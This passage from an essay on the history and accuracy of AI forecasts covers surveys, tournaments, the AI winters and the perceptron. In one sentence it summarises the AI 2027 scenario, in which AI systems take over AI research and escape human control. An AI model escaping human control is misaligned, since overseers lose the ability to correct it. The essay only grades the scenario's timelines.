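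This is partly right, because anyone who said in 1957 that a machine would never beat the world champion was more wrong than Simon. But Simon had given a date, and a government that planned a ten-year programme around it would have wasted its money. Of his predictions, the one about chess came closest to succeeding, but Gobet adds that Simon was disappointed by how Deep Blue won. Simon had expected programs to play well by choosing a few promising moves, as people do, whereas Deep Blue won mostly by brute force.

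### What other researchers expected in 1972

Simon's predictions are famous because they were bold, and they give a poor picture of what his colleagues thought. The earliest survey Muehlhauser found, from 1972, covers 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Of these, 27% expected computers to show adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected it to take 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected it to take longer.

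Nearly three quarters of the respondents expected human-level AI to arrive after 1992, and they were right that it would not come sooner. The 32% who named a date between 1992 and 2022 were probably wrong, since few people would say that human-level AI existed by 2022. The largest group, who named a later date, could still be right. Nobody asked the respondents how confident they were, so no one can compute a Brier score for them.

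The survey shows that a historian who quotes only Simon and Minsky is quoting the optimistic end of the field. It doesn't show that researchers had always been this cautious, because by 1972 they had already seen machine translation fail and the limits of the perceptron proved.

### Ninety-five dated predictions

Armstrong and Sotala tried to replace anecdotes with data. They used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. The dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common.

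They then tested two popular jokes about AI forecasters. The first is that people predict human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. This seems unfair, because of 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second is that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. The predictions fit this joke better, since 21 of 62 by experts and 13 of 33 by non-experts were for 16 to 25 years ahead.

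The British mathematician I. J. Good twice forecast major advances in AI roughly two decades ahead. Muehlhauser quotes his 1962 guess that machines would take over the most difficult problems of science by 1978, 16 years later. In 1970, Good expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, 24 years later.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, which suggested that expertise added nothing. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that this finding rested on a misread spreadsheet. The public data had no column separating experts from non-experts, but it did have one for how each person had arrived at the prediction, with "expert authority" as a possible entry. That label appeared on 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts.

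The label meant roughly that the prediction relied on an expert's unexplained judgement. A journalist who quoted a scientist could therefore count as an expert, and an AI researcher who gave reasons as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and Good himself were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, but *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) had already repeated the finding, and readers can still come across it there.

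After the correction, Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who made them. In his table, "AGI researchers" are people trying to build artificial general intelligence, as opposed to AI researchers in general.

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
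| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, though some of them are very small. AGI researchers are the most optimistic, which isn't surprising, since someone who thinks AGI is a century away is unlikely to spend a career trying to build it. The table doesn't show whether they also know more than the other groups.

The wide disagreement remains after the correction, because it never depended on the misread column. The preference for dates 10 to 25 years away still holds in every group except "others". Armstrong and Sotala's remaining point, that recent predictions resembled the 15 that had already failed, is weaker than it sounds. A prediction made in 1970 for 2050 could not have failed by 2012, so the failures were bound to be forecasts of the near future.

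Muehlhauser doubts that the sample represents AI forecasters. Of the 65 predictions in the version he examined, 5 came from the first AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. He lists another 29 as "other", which brings the total to 75 instead of 65, so one of his counts must be wrong. (Nineteen would fit both the total of 65 and his statement that the first three groups make up about 70%.) The people who assembled the collection worked for an institute with ties to the futurists and to the website that published most of the interviews. A search in other circles might have found different predicted dates.

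### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey avoids the problem that only people with striking opinions publish them. Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, has run the largest surveys, beginning in 2016 with authors from two leading machine-learning conferences. It asked some respondents when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others, chosen at random, when machines could be built to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. It told both groups to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. The table gives the years in which the combined answers reached a 50% chance.

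| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The two columns contradict each other. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations therefore can't be later than the date for tasks, yet in 2023 it was 69 years later. The survey assigned the questions at random, so the gap comes from the wording. Perhaps people who read "every task" picture the tasks they know, while "every occupation" makes them think of priests, nursery teachers and surgeons. A journalist reporting what AI researchers expected in 2023 could honestly have written either 2047 or 2116.

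Answers this sensitive to wording are unlikely to reflect careful calculation. The predicted date for tasks also moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT had just become popular. The respondents may have learned a great deal in that year, but if so, they knew much less in 2022 than their answers implied. Most people invited didn't reply (about 79% in 2016 and 85% in 2023), and we don't know whether their views differ.

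Some of the nearer forecasts can now be checked, and at least one was too late. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, but high-school teachers were already seeing such essays in 2023.

### Scored forecasts since 2019

Better evidence comes from tournaments, in which many people answer precise questions with deadlines. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, and offered prize money. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) graded the forecasts on the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

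Errors in opposite directions cancelled out, so the forecasts as a whole leaned neither too high nor too low. Forecasters underestimated how quickly benchmark scores would rise and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the value of technology companies, though that could be chance. Their overestimates tended to be large, with the true value often below the range they had considered likely.

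Prieto thinks some of the questions had little to do with progress in AI, such as those about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. He judged the forecasts overall to be only a little better than chance. About 70% of them beat a guess with probability spread evenly over the possible answers, and their average score was well below that for all comparable questions on the site. Forecasts made two years ahead were no worse than those made less than a year ahead. This is surprising, and may just reflect how weak the short-range forecasts were.

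The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict, compared specialists with *superforecasters*, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments on other subjects. In 2022 it asked both groups how likely an AI system was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, by 2025. The superforecasters put the chance at 2.3% and the AI specialists at 8.6%, and an AI system reached that standard in July 2025.

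On that question the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the specialists' was 0.84, both close to the worst possible. Both groups also did badly on three benchmarks. Across the four questions, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and the specialists 24.6%. The specialists did better than the superforecasters, who had the best general record, but both groups were much too pessimistic about AI. Participants in the same tournament overestimated progress in producing clean hydrogen and in removing carbon dioxide from the air, so the results do not support the conclusion that experts always underestimate technology.

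Since 2025 the institute has also surveyed a standing panel of several hundred specialists. In an early round, the median member expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030. This forecast is useful because it is about work rather than test scores, but nobody can check it for years.

Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, a more enthusiastic group, half of whom expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath and nearly right for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems (1.1 expected, 1.13 achieved). They were too low on OSWorld, a test of using ordinary computer programs (60% expected, 72.6% achieved), and expected only about half of the revenue that AI companies achieved.

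The forecasters overestimated how worried the public would become. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

Three of the questions allow a Brier score. OpenAI rates the dangers of its own models, and the forecasters gave the probability that each rating would rise during the year. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for the ability of models to act on their own. All three ratings rose. The squared errors are 0.16, 0.49 and about 0.12. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% each time would have scored. Three questions are too few to conclude much, but this score is worse than the forecasters' good results on benchmarks would suggest.

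Many participants also gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On the benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the answer, so participants seem to have judged their uncertainty about test scores fairly well. On revenue, only 58% did, which suggests they were overconfident.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI systems might take over AI research and then escape human control. It is the most detailed of the third wave's forecasts that give dates. It predicted, for instance, that by mid-2025 AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on OSWorld.

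The scenario's dates for both benchmarks were too early. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was still about 81% at the end of the year, and systems passed 65% on OSWorld a few months late. In early 2026, the project graded its own scenario and judged that the things it could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario has AI systems replacing human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would take 35 months and happen in early 2028. A scenario can therefore be wrong about speed by about a third and still be much closer to events than a forecast that little would happen.

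Scores on SWE-bench Verified may have fallen short of the forecast more because of flaws in the test than because of limits in the models. OpenAI's later audit implies that skill alone could earn at most about 84%, so the forecast of 85% in effect required a model to solve every sound question. Epoch AI seems to have been wrong when it doubted, before the audit, that faulty questions had held scores down. It based that doubt on earlier estimates that put the error rate at 5% to 10%.

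Like Simon, the project graded itself, though less generously. Self-grading is risky even when the forecaster is honest. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers check the predictions that Ray Kurzweil made in 1999 for the following decade. The predictions were surprisingly good, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate.

Checking a scenario also requires knowing how likely its writers thought it was. Epoch AI notes that Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, at one point had a median date of about 2031 for artificial general intelligence. He thought the events of the scenario were possible in 2027, but not more likely than not. If they haven't happened by the end of that year, that alone won't refute his forecast.

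### Dreyfus and other early sceptics

Sceptics' records need the same check, and the best early sceptics are not the most famous. Muehlhauser describes a 1961 panel discussion at which John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, began by saying that he was no expert on computers. John McCarthy told him that his picture of what computers could do was almost completely false. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted", and when Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait. Five years later Pierce chaired ALPAC, the committee whose report ended most American spending on machine translation.

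At the same discussion, Claude Shannon doubted that the computers of the day were suited to recognising patterns or translating languages. He suggested a different sort of machine, in which components worked together in groups and no single one had a describable function. This is a fair description of a neural network. His suggestion doesn't count as a successful forecast because he gave no date, but he had identified the kind of machine these tasks needed.

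Hubert Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, divided intelligent activity into four types and argued that computers could be programmed for only two of them. He thought progress on the other two would require computers "of an entirely different sort", of which the only existing example was the human brain.

Armstrong and colleagues think much of Dreyfus's report was right. Dreyfus noticed that AI projects kept starting with a quick success, followed by large claims and then unexpected trouble, and he predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade in the same way. He saw that programs would struggle with ambiguous sentences, which people understand by using context. He also saw that people recognise objects by processes they aren't aware of and so can't write down as rules. These were good reasons for doubt, and they describe what went wrong with rule-based AI over the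 next twenty years.

He was wrong about what would follow. He concluded that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run people would have to think about "non-digital automata". Digital computers now handle ambiguous sentences and recognise objects. Armstrong and colleagues attribute his mistake to overconfidence, which they think affects even the best forecasters.

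They also credit Dreyfus with predicting that decent chess programs were a long way off, which seems too generous. MacHack VI reached the level of a good high-school player within two years. According to CASTAC, an anthropology blog, Dreyfus accepted an invitation to play it and lost. The program's author remarked that Dreyfus wasn't a particularly good player. The blog also says Dreyfus believed that a computer couldn't beat even a child, but he always maintained that he had only been describing the programs that existed when he wrote.

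Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anybody could have known in 1965 that Dreyfus was worth listening to. He was a philosopher with no background in computing, and he was contradicting people who had built the machines. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop were highly qualified, but they were badly wrong when they proposed that ten people might make a significant advance in a single summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Muehlhauser thinks he would have sided with the sceptics if he had studied the field for more than 40 hours. If he had spent fewer than 15 hours and talked mostly to the optimists, he thinks he might have shared their optimism. He admits that he can't really know, since he read Dreyfus fifty years later.

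The chess player David Levy made a much better forecast than Dreyfus did, because it was so narrow. In 1968 he bet that no computer would beat him within ten years. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* describes how he won in 1978 by defeating CHESS 4.7, then a very strong program. The bet had a deadline, a clear test and a penalty for being wrong. It also shows how much a sceptic's success depends on the deadline. A program called Deep Thought beat Levy in 1989, so he would have lost the same bet over 25 years.

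### Brooks and Marcus

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a sceptic of the third wave, published a long list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review it in public every New Year until 2050. Many of the predictions have the form "no earlier than" a given date. He was right, for example, that forecasts of a rapid switch to driverless cars were far too hopeful.

But Brooks also predicted that no driverless taxi service in a large American city would let passengers choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. The prediction holds only if the cars don't count as driverless because people at a remote centre sometimes help them. That seems too strict a definition for cars with nobody at the wheel, and on an ordinary reading he was wrong by eight years. He also predicted that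 a robot able to get around almost any American home would not exist in a laboratory before 2026 or be on sale before 2030, and those dates look more likely to hold.

A "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event happens before the stated date. Someone who picks distant dates will therefore look right for years, whether or not she knows anything, so it would be a mistake to count each passing year as another success.

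The psychologist Gary Marcus has a mixed record too. In March 2022 he published an essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He gave no date or measure, so nobody can score the claim, but a reader who took it to mean that language models would soon stop improving was misled, since GPT-4 came out a year later. His predictions for 2025 were more careful. He wrote that artificial general intelligence wouldn't arrive that year, that models would keep making things up, and that AI agents would be unreliable outside narrow uses. These predictions were broadly right, but also fairly safe, because most years resemble the year before.

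Marcus took a larger risk in 2022, when he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on what AI could do by the end of 2029. Musk never accepted. Marcus had named five tasks and said he would lose if machines managed three. One task was to cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, which no robot is close to doing. Another was to turn proofs as mathematicians write them into a form that a computer can check. Claude has since done this for Fermat's Last Theorem. Marcus asked for *arbitrary* proofs, so he hasn't strictly lost that item, but few people in 2022 would have expected the outcome to be in doubt by 2026.

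### Why one good year proves little

A forecaster who did well last year may still know nothing about human-level AI. Epoch AI split the participants in its review into those who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 and those who expected this later. Over a year of results, the second group scored slightly better on the benchmark questions, but the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.39).

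Both groups expected similar test scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Ege Erdil, who founded an AI company and expects human-level AI to take decades, can accept a steep rise on every benchmark because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to the progress still needed. An outcome favours one view over another only if it was more likely under that view. Suppose someone thinks the fast and slow views are equally likely, then sees a result that had a 60% chance under the fast view and a 50% chance under the slow one. She should now put 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%, on the fast view. Many such results would together be much stronger evidence if they were independent, but all the benchmark questions for a single year depend on the same few models.

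The Forecasting Research Institute found much the same in its tournament. Forecasters' accuracy on questions that came due by 2025 had no apparent relation to how likely they thought AI was to cause a catastrophe later in the century.

Practice doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Sotala cite research finding that experts need quick feedback on many similar cases to judge well. A weather forecaster finds out every day whether she was right, but human-level AI will arrive at most once, and anyone who predicts it for 2045 gets no feedback until then. Armstrong and Sotala also separate goals that take only more work from goals that need a new idea. People estimate the first kind tolerably well, but mathematicians rarely try to say when someone will prove a famous conjecture. A record of short-term forecasts can show that a forecaster is able to judge how far present methods will get in a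 year, but not whether human-level AI needs an idea that nobody has had yet.

Questions are more useful if they will be settled soon and the two sides expect different answers. In December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, bet on ten tasks, including writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and making a discovery worth a Nobel. If AI systems can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above 91%.

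## Comparing the third wave with the first two

Many people distrust AI forecasts without checking any forecaster's record, because the field has overpromised before. Muehlhauser wrote his history partly to test this view, having met people who thought that AI had been repeatedly over-hyped and that current projections were therefore also probably too optimistic.

### The argument from past failure

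Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. In earlier waves, experts predicted human-level AI soon.
2. They were wrong.
3. Today's predictions rest on the same kind of evidence.
4. So today's predictions are probably wrong too.

Experts in the first wave did make such predictions. Besides Simon and Minsky, I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 13 and 30 years. Hans Moravec later wrote that John McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. But the vast majority of early publications on AI gave no dates, and Muehlhauser thinks the researchers who doubted rapid progress may have had less reason to write about it.

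Muehlhauser found that people in the second wave mostly promised narrow expert systems. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that he worried a fad would create "romantic expectations" and end in disappointment. A few projects were more ambitious, such as Japan's Fifth Generation project, which was supposed to produce machines that could hold conversations and reason like people. But few people in the second wave forecast human-level AI, so sceptics are wrong to count the whole wave as a failed forecast of it.

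The famous predictions were wrong about the dates, but a prediction can fail many times before it comes true. If somebody predicted once a decade, starting in 1950, that human-level AI would arrive within 20 years, and it arrived in 2035 (a date chosen purely for illustration), the seven predictions from 1950 to 2010 would be wrong and the 2020 prediction would be right. Anyone who judged the 2020 prediction by the earlier seven would have rejected it.

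Speech recognition followed this course. In 1971 DARPA began a five-year programme, hoping for a system that would obey a pilot's spoken commands. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon produced one that understood words only in a particular order, and DARPA, which felt misled, cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year. But by the end of the 1990s ordinary personal computers could take dictation well enough to be useful, as the historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM.

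Two waves also make a very small *reference class*, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that if something has failed in all *n* attempts, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is 1/(*n* + 2). That gives a 33% chance of success after one failure and 25% after two. Two failures therefore prove little by themselves, though these figures aren't estimates for human-level AI, since we know a good deal else about it. Counting each failed forecast separately would give more cases, but they wouldn't be independent, because forecasts that relied on the same few methods failed for the same reasons.

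It also isn't obvious which cases belong in the reference class. Haigh points out in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that people in the 1960s also made over-optimistic predictions about computer graphics, databases and communication by computer, and that later systems eventually surpassed them. Someone who starts from promises made for computers in the 1960s will be more hopeful than someone who starts from promises made for AI. Which promises count as promises for AI depends partly on what researchers called their work. IBM's speech researchers in the 1970s didn't call theirs AI, and neither did most people who worked on neural networks in the 1980s, though the term now refers mainly to descendants of their methods.

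### What optimism is worth as evidence

The numbers in this example are invented. Before looking at any evidence, someone thinks there is a 10% chance that human-level AI is less than 20 years away. She then hears that prominent researchers are optimistic. Researchers were also optimistic in the 1960s, when it was much further off, so she assumes that they sound like this in 95% of the periods when the goal is near and 85% of the periods when it is not. If *p* is her starting probability, and *a* and *b* are the chances of seeing the evidence when the goal is near and when it is far, Bayes' theorem gives her new probability as:

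*p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the goal is near | Chance of seeing it if the goal is far | The 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent researchers are optimistic | 95% | 85% | 11% |
| Machines do many kinds of paid work unaided | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| The same, but more common than she thought when the goal is far | 60% | 40% | 14% |

The experts' optimism changes her estimate by one percentage point. Past failures are a good reason to ignore that optimism, because they suggest that experts are optimistic whether or not they are right. But they aren't a reason to go below the starting probability of 10%. A sceptic who concludes that the experts are "probably wrong" is therefore relying on that low starting probability, which needs its own defence.

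Work that machines can rarely do unless human-level AI is near would be much better evidence. Her 10% would rise to 40% if machines did it, and the same numbers would lower it to about 5% if they didn't. But people may be wrong about which work is of this kind. Championship chess seemed to be such work until Deep Blue won mainly by searching. The last row of the table shows the effect of such a mistake. If machines can often do many kinds of paid work while human-level AI is still far off, seeing them do it raises the probability only to 14%.

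People who disagree about the third wave often agree about what the systems have done, but differ over how surprising it would be if human-level AI were still decades away. Past waves help answer that question only if we know why they failed.

### How the second wave ended

Several things went wrong for AI in the late 1980s, and most had little to do with the limits of machine intelligence. The market for AI hardware collapsed first. Researchers wrote most AI programs in Lisp, and companies such as Symbolics sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run it fast. Makers of general-purpose workstations, such as Sun and Apollo, had far more customers, and Senator explains that the specialised machines couldn't keep up. By 1987 some of the cheaper computers were as powerful as the Lisp machines, and an industry worth about half a billion dollars lost its market within a year.

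IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* blames this hardware for the crash in expert systems as well. That can't be the whole explanation, because the software also became available on ordinary computers, which should have made it cheaper to use. Haigh gives a better reason in Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*. Companies that had bought systems to automate expertise had to hire new experts to maintain them. By 1989 the Digital Equipment Corporation had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, and few other companies could afford that, especially since a shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages.

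Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas that some doubted were practical. Researchers in both fields built impressive prototypes, won the Turing Award (computing's highest honour) and founded companies. The database companies thrived, and Oracle became one of the most successful businesses in the world. In the early 1980s, an investor who looked only for signs of a boom would have struggled to tell the two technologies apart. The difference was that an ordinary company could use a relational database without a staff of specialists.

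Governments had paid for much of the boom, largely out of fear of each other. Japan set aside $850 million for the Fifth Generation project, whose goals included translating languages and interpreting pictures. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who had led the development of expert systems, campaigned in the United States for a response on the scale of the space shuttle program. The Japanese project had not met its main goals by 1991 and ended quietly in June 1992.

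DARPA's response to Japan, the Strategic Computing Initiative, began in 1983. DARPA promised Congress military uses such as self-driving vehicles, assuming that existing methods of vision, language and reasoning would work on a large scale once hardware improved. This extrapolation from demonstrations was mostly wrong. By 1985 DARPA had spent $100 million on 92 projects. In 1987 Jack Schwarz took over its computing office, dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI funding severely. DARPA gave up on the autonomous vehicle at the end of that year.

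Even this failure was only partial. Work on speech recognition went well, and a planning program called DART was later very useful to the US military in the 1991 Gulf War. The initiative also supported the Carnegie Mellon group whose van steered itself across most of the United States in 1995. A reviewer in 1988 would have been right to call the work on self-driving vehicles a failure at that point, but would have missed the progress that followed as the work continued for decades.

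Haigh writes that the AI winter arrived "just as described" at the 1984 panel. This is roughly right, though events were in some ways milder than Drew McDermott's scenario. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low in about 1999. Companies kept writing rule-based programs but called them "business logic". Grants became harder to get, but Haigh has found no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left in large numbers.

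### The dispute over the first winter

Histories of AI usually describe an earlier winter, from about 1974 to 1980, after harsh reviews of machine translation and British AI research. But Nils Nilsson remembered most of these years as "boomtimes". In a passage quoted by Muehlhauser, he wrote that the promise of important applications had "sustained overall funding levels" despite the Lighthill report and a law that restricted American military money to work with military uses.

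Haigh goes further and says that the first winter never happened. He found that membership rose in the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The growth of computing in general can't explain this rise, because total ACM membership grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. By 1978, one ACM member in eleven belonged to the AI group. About 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977.

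He suspects that the story of an AI winter came from a few famous laboratories that did go through one, whether or not others did. DARPA had given MIT and Stanford large sums with few conditions, so they lost the most when the rules changed. Their researchers and graduates were also the people most likely to give speeches and write memoirs. Moravec recalled hearing that DARPA officials wanted to teach some researchers a lesson by cutting their two-million-dollar contracts to almost nothing.

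Membership figures are limited evidence too, because joining a society costs little and a student who joined in 1977 showed only that she was interested in AI. Haigh's numbers refute the claim that the field shrank, but they don't show how badly funding fell.

The dispute matters to the argument from past failure because neither of the first two waves clearly fits the usual story, in which experts promise human-level AI, fail, and lose their funding. Experts made and broke that promise in the first wave, but historians disagree about whether a general winter followed. Everyone agrees that a winter followed the second wave, but most of its experts had promised narrower things. A sceptic can still say that the field has often promised more than it delivered, but not that the whole story has happened twice.

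### The fall and return of the perceptron

The checks described so far should expose most false claims, but they can also lead someone to reject real progress. The perceptron is the clearest case. Rosenblatt's machine of the late 1950s had a camera with 400 pixels, a layer of 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. Someone who applied the checks to it in 1970 would have found a newspaper prediction of conscious machines, a demonstration using punch cards the builders had chosen, no commercial use and no measured trend. They would also have found Minsky and Papert's proof that a single layer couldn't detect whether exactly one of two switches was on. This evidence justified rejecting the claims made for the machine, but today's language models descend from that machine.

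Two layers are enough to solve the problem with the switches. Each switch counts as 1 when on and 0 when off. One unit in the first layer outputs 1 if the switches add up to more than 0.5, meaning at least one is on, and 0 otherwise. Another outputs 1 if they add up to more than 1.5, meaning both are on, and 0 otherwise. The second layer subtracts the second unit's output from the first's and outputs "yes" if the result is above 0.5, and "no" otherwise. With one switch on, the result is 1 − 0 = 1, so the output is "yes". With both on it is 1 − 1 = 0, and with neither on it is 0 − 0 = 0, so the output is "no" in both cases.

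A person can work out these weights by hand, but in the 1960s nobody had a good way for a machine to find them from examples. If a unit can output only yes or no, a slight change to one weight usually leaves the output unchanged, so it doesn't show whether the weight should be raised or lowered. Researchers solved this by letting each unit output a smooth range of values. The computer can then start from the error at the output and work backwards through the layers, calculating how much a small change in each weight would alter the error. In a 1986 paper in *Nature*, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how well this procedure, called *backpropagation*, could work.

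By then most computer scientists had stopped paying attention to neural networks. Patrick Winston's 1977 AI textbook, the most widely used of its day, didn't mention them. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook gave them two sentences, which Haigh quotes. She wrote of attempts to train random networks that "none of them have met with any degree of success", and that she would therefore not discuss the approach further. Her description of past results was close to the truth, but it was a mistake to treat the method as not worth knowing about because it hadn't worked.

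The method survived outside the leading AI laboratories. Rumelhart was a psychologist, and other researchers worked in engineering departments or under the name "pattern recognition". Haigh traces its first prominent success to Bell Labs, where researchers trained networks on handwritten ZIP codes from the US Postal Service. Banks' cheque-reading machines began using the technology in 1996. Even so, neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s.

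Some people argue that giving neural networks less attention in the 1980s and 1990s was also prudent, given the results available. Most neglected methods never make a comeback. Artificial life, for example, which tried to evolve self-copying programs, attracted much excitement in the early 1990s and then faded. The perceptron's history is a reason to distinguish methods that nobody has shown to work from methods that can't work, and to keep funding a few people to try methods that have failed.

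### What learning from data changes

The best argument that the third wave is different concerns how its systems get their knowledge. In the 1970s most researchers thought a computer would need a great deal of background knowledge just to understand a sentence. Haigh remembers two examples from his student days, "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". To see that "flies" is a verb in the first and a noun in the second, a program apparently has to know that fruit flies exist and time flies don't.

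Doug Lenat's Cyc project, which began in the 1980s, tried to supply such knowledge by hand. Lenat estimated that writing an encyclopedia's worth of facts and rules would take 2,000 years of human work, after which the program would have enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. Cyc now has about 30 million rules and has not fulfilled that vision.

IBM's speech group, led by Fred Jelinek, had a computer estimate from a large body of text how likely each word was to follow another, instead of writing rules of grammar. If a sound could be either of two words, the program favoured the one more likely to come next. Electronic text was scarce, and the group's best source was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had typed up while defending itself in competition cases. By 1984 the system could transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe took all night to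 process one sentence. As computers got faster and collections of text grew, the same general approach was used in a consumer product.

Under the older method, specialists had to do more work for every new subject, so success in one subject was weak evidence about the next. SHRDLU's skill with blocks was no help to a program that diagnosed infections. A learning method can improve with more data and computing power while the program stays much the same, and the scaling laws predict part of this improvement. One language model, trained in one way, can also translate, write software and prove theorems. Its success at one task is therefore better evidence about how it will do at others than it was for programs in the first two waves.

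Haigh describes another difference in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM. From the 1950s to the 1990s, AI methods that worked on small laboratory problems usually disappointed on practical ones, but in the 2010s neural networks exceeded expectations in one application after another. We would expect such surprises if forecasters were underestimating a method. Some AI projects still failed as earlier ones had. IBM, for example, lost billions trying to build a healthcare business on Watson, the program that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

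Haigh himself isn't persuaded that language models are close to human-level AI. He tested ChatGPT on the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant tries to pick which of three doors hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, then opens another door to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining door raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, and ChatGPT explained this correctly. Haigh then changed a word or two to make six versions in which switching doesn't help. ChatGPT recommended switching in all of them, even when the host had revealed the car.

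This is good evidence that the model was copying a familiar answer. But Haigh published the test in February 2025, so the result may not apply to current models. The more lasting problem is that models need data or a way of checking answers in order to learn. The economist Daron Acemoglu argues that where no one has recorded which outcomes were good, a model can only learn what people do and won't do better than they do. That is plausible for much of management or social work, but it doesn't apply to board games or formal mathematics, where a computer can check the result.

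### Extrapolating from past success

In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, an essay from about 2022, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that the enthusiasts' beliefs contain a good deal of truth. Neural networks are more general than earlier learning methods. Researchers have made a lot of progress by making them bigger, and have repeatedly proved sceptics wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor think the mistake is to assume that a method which has overcome one kind of obstacle will overcome every other kind.

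They separate problems of perception, such as recognising a face, from problems of judgement and from predicting what will happen to people. More examples help greatly with perception. But a person's future depends on events that no one has recorded yet, and they note that elaborate systems for predicting social outcomes have trouble beating simple statistical formulas. They add that people sometimes can't agree on what a system should predict, citing a study of data scientists in car financing who struggled to define what their model was meant to estimate.

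This distinction has held up better than the essay's tone. The essay dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent as not worth arguing with, and described deep learning as working well in "a limited set of domains and tasks". That set has since grown to include much of programming and mathematics. But the advice to ask what kind of obstacle remains is still sound. For example, a company may need to decide who is responsible for a machine's mistakes, and building a larger network won't resolve that question.

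The essay also describes the reverse of the argument from past failure. Some researchers reason that sceptics wrongly said neural networks couldn't do certain tasks, so today's sceptics are wrong too. This argument has the same weakness as the sceptics' version, because past sceptics were wrong about particular tasks, and that doesn't show whether the next task is of the same kind.

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that much of the disagreement is about how to read history and can't be reduced to technical facts. They call people who expect AI to change society profoundly "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics". Each camp's view has a strong form, whose holders are sure of it or reject long-range forecasting altogether, and a weak form, whose holders reason with probabilities and rival models.

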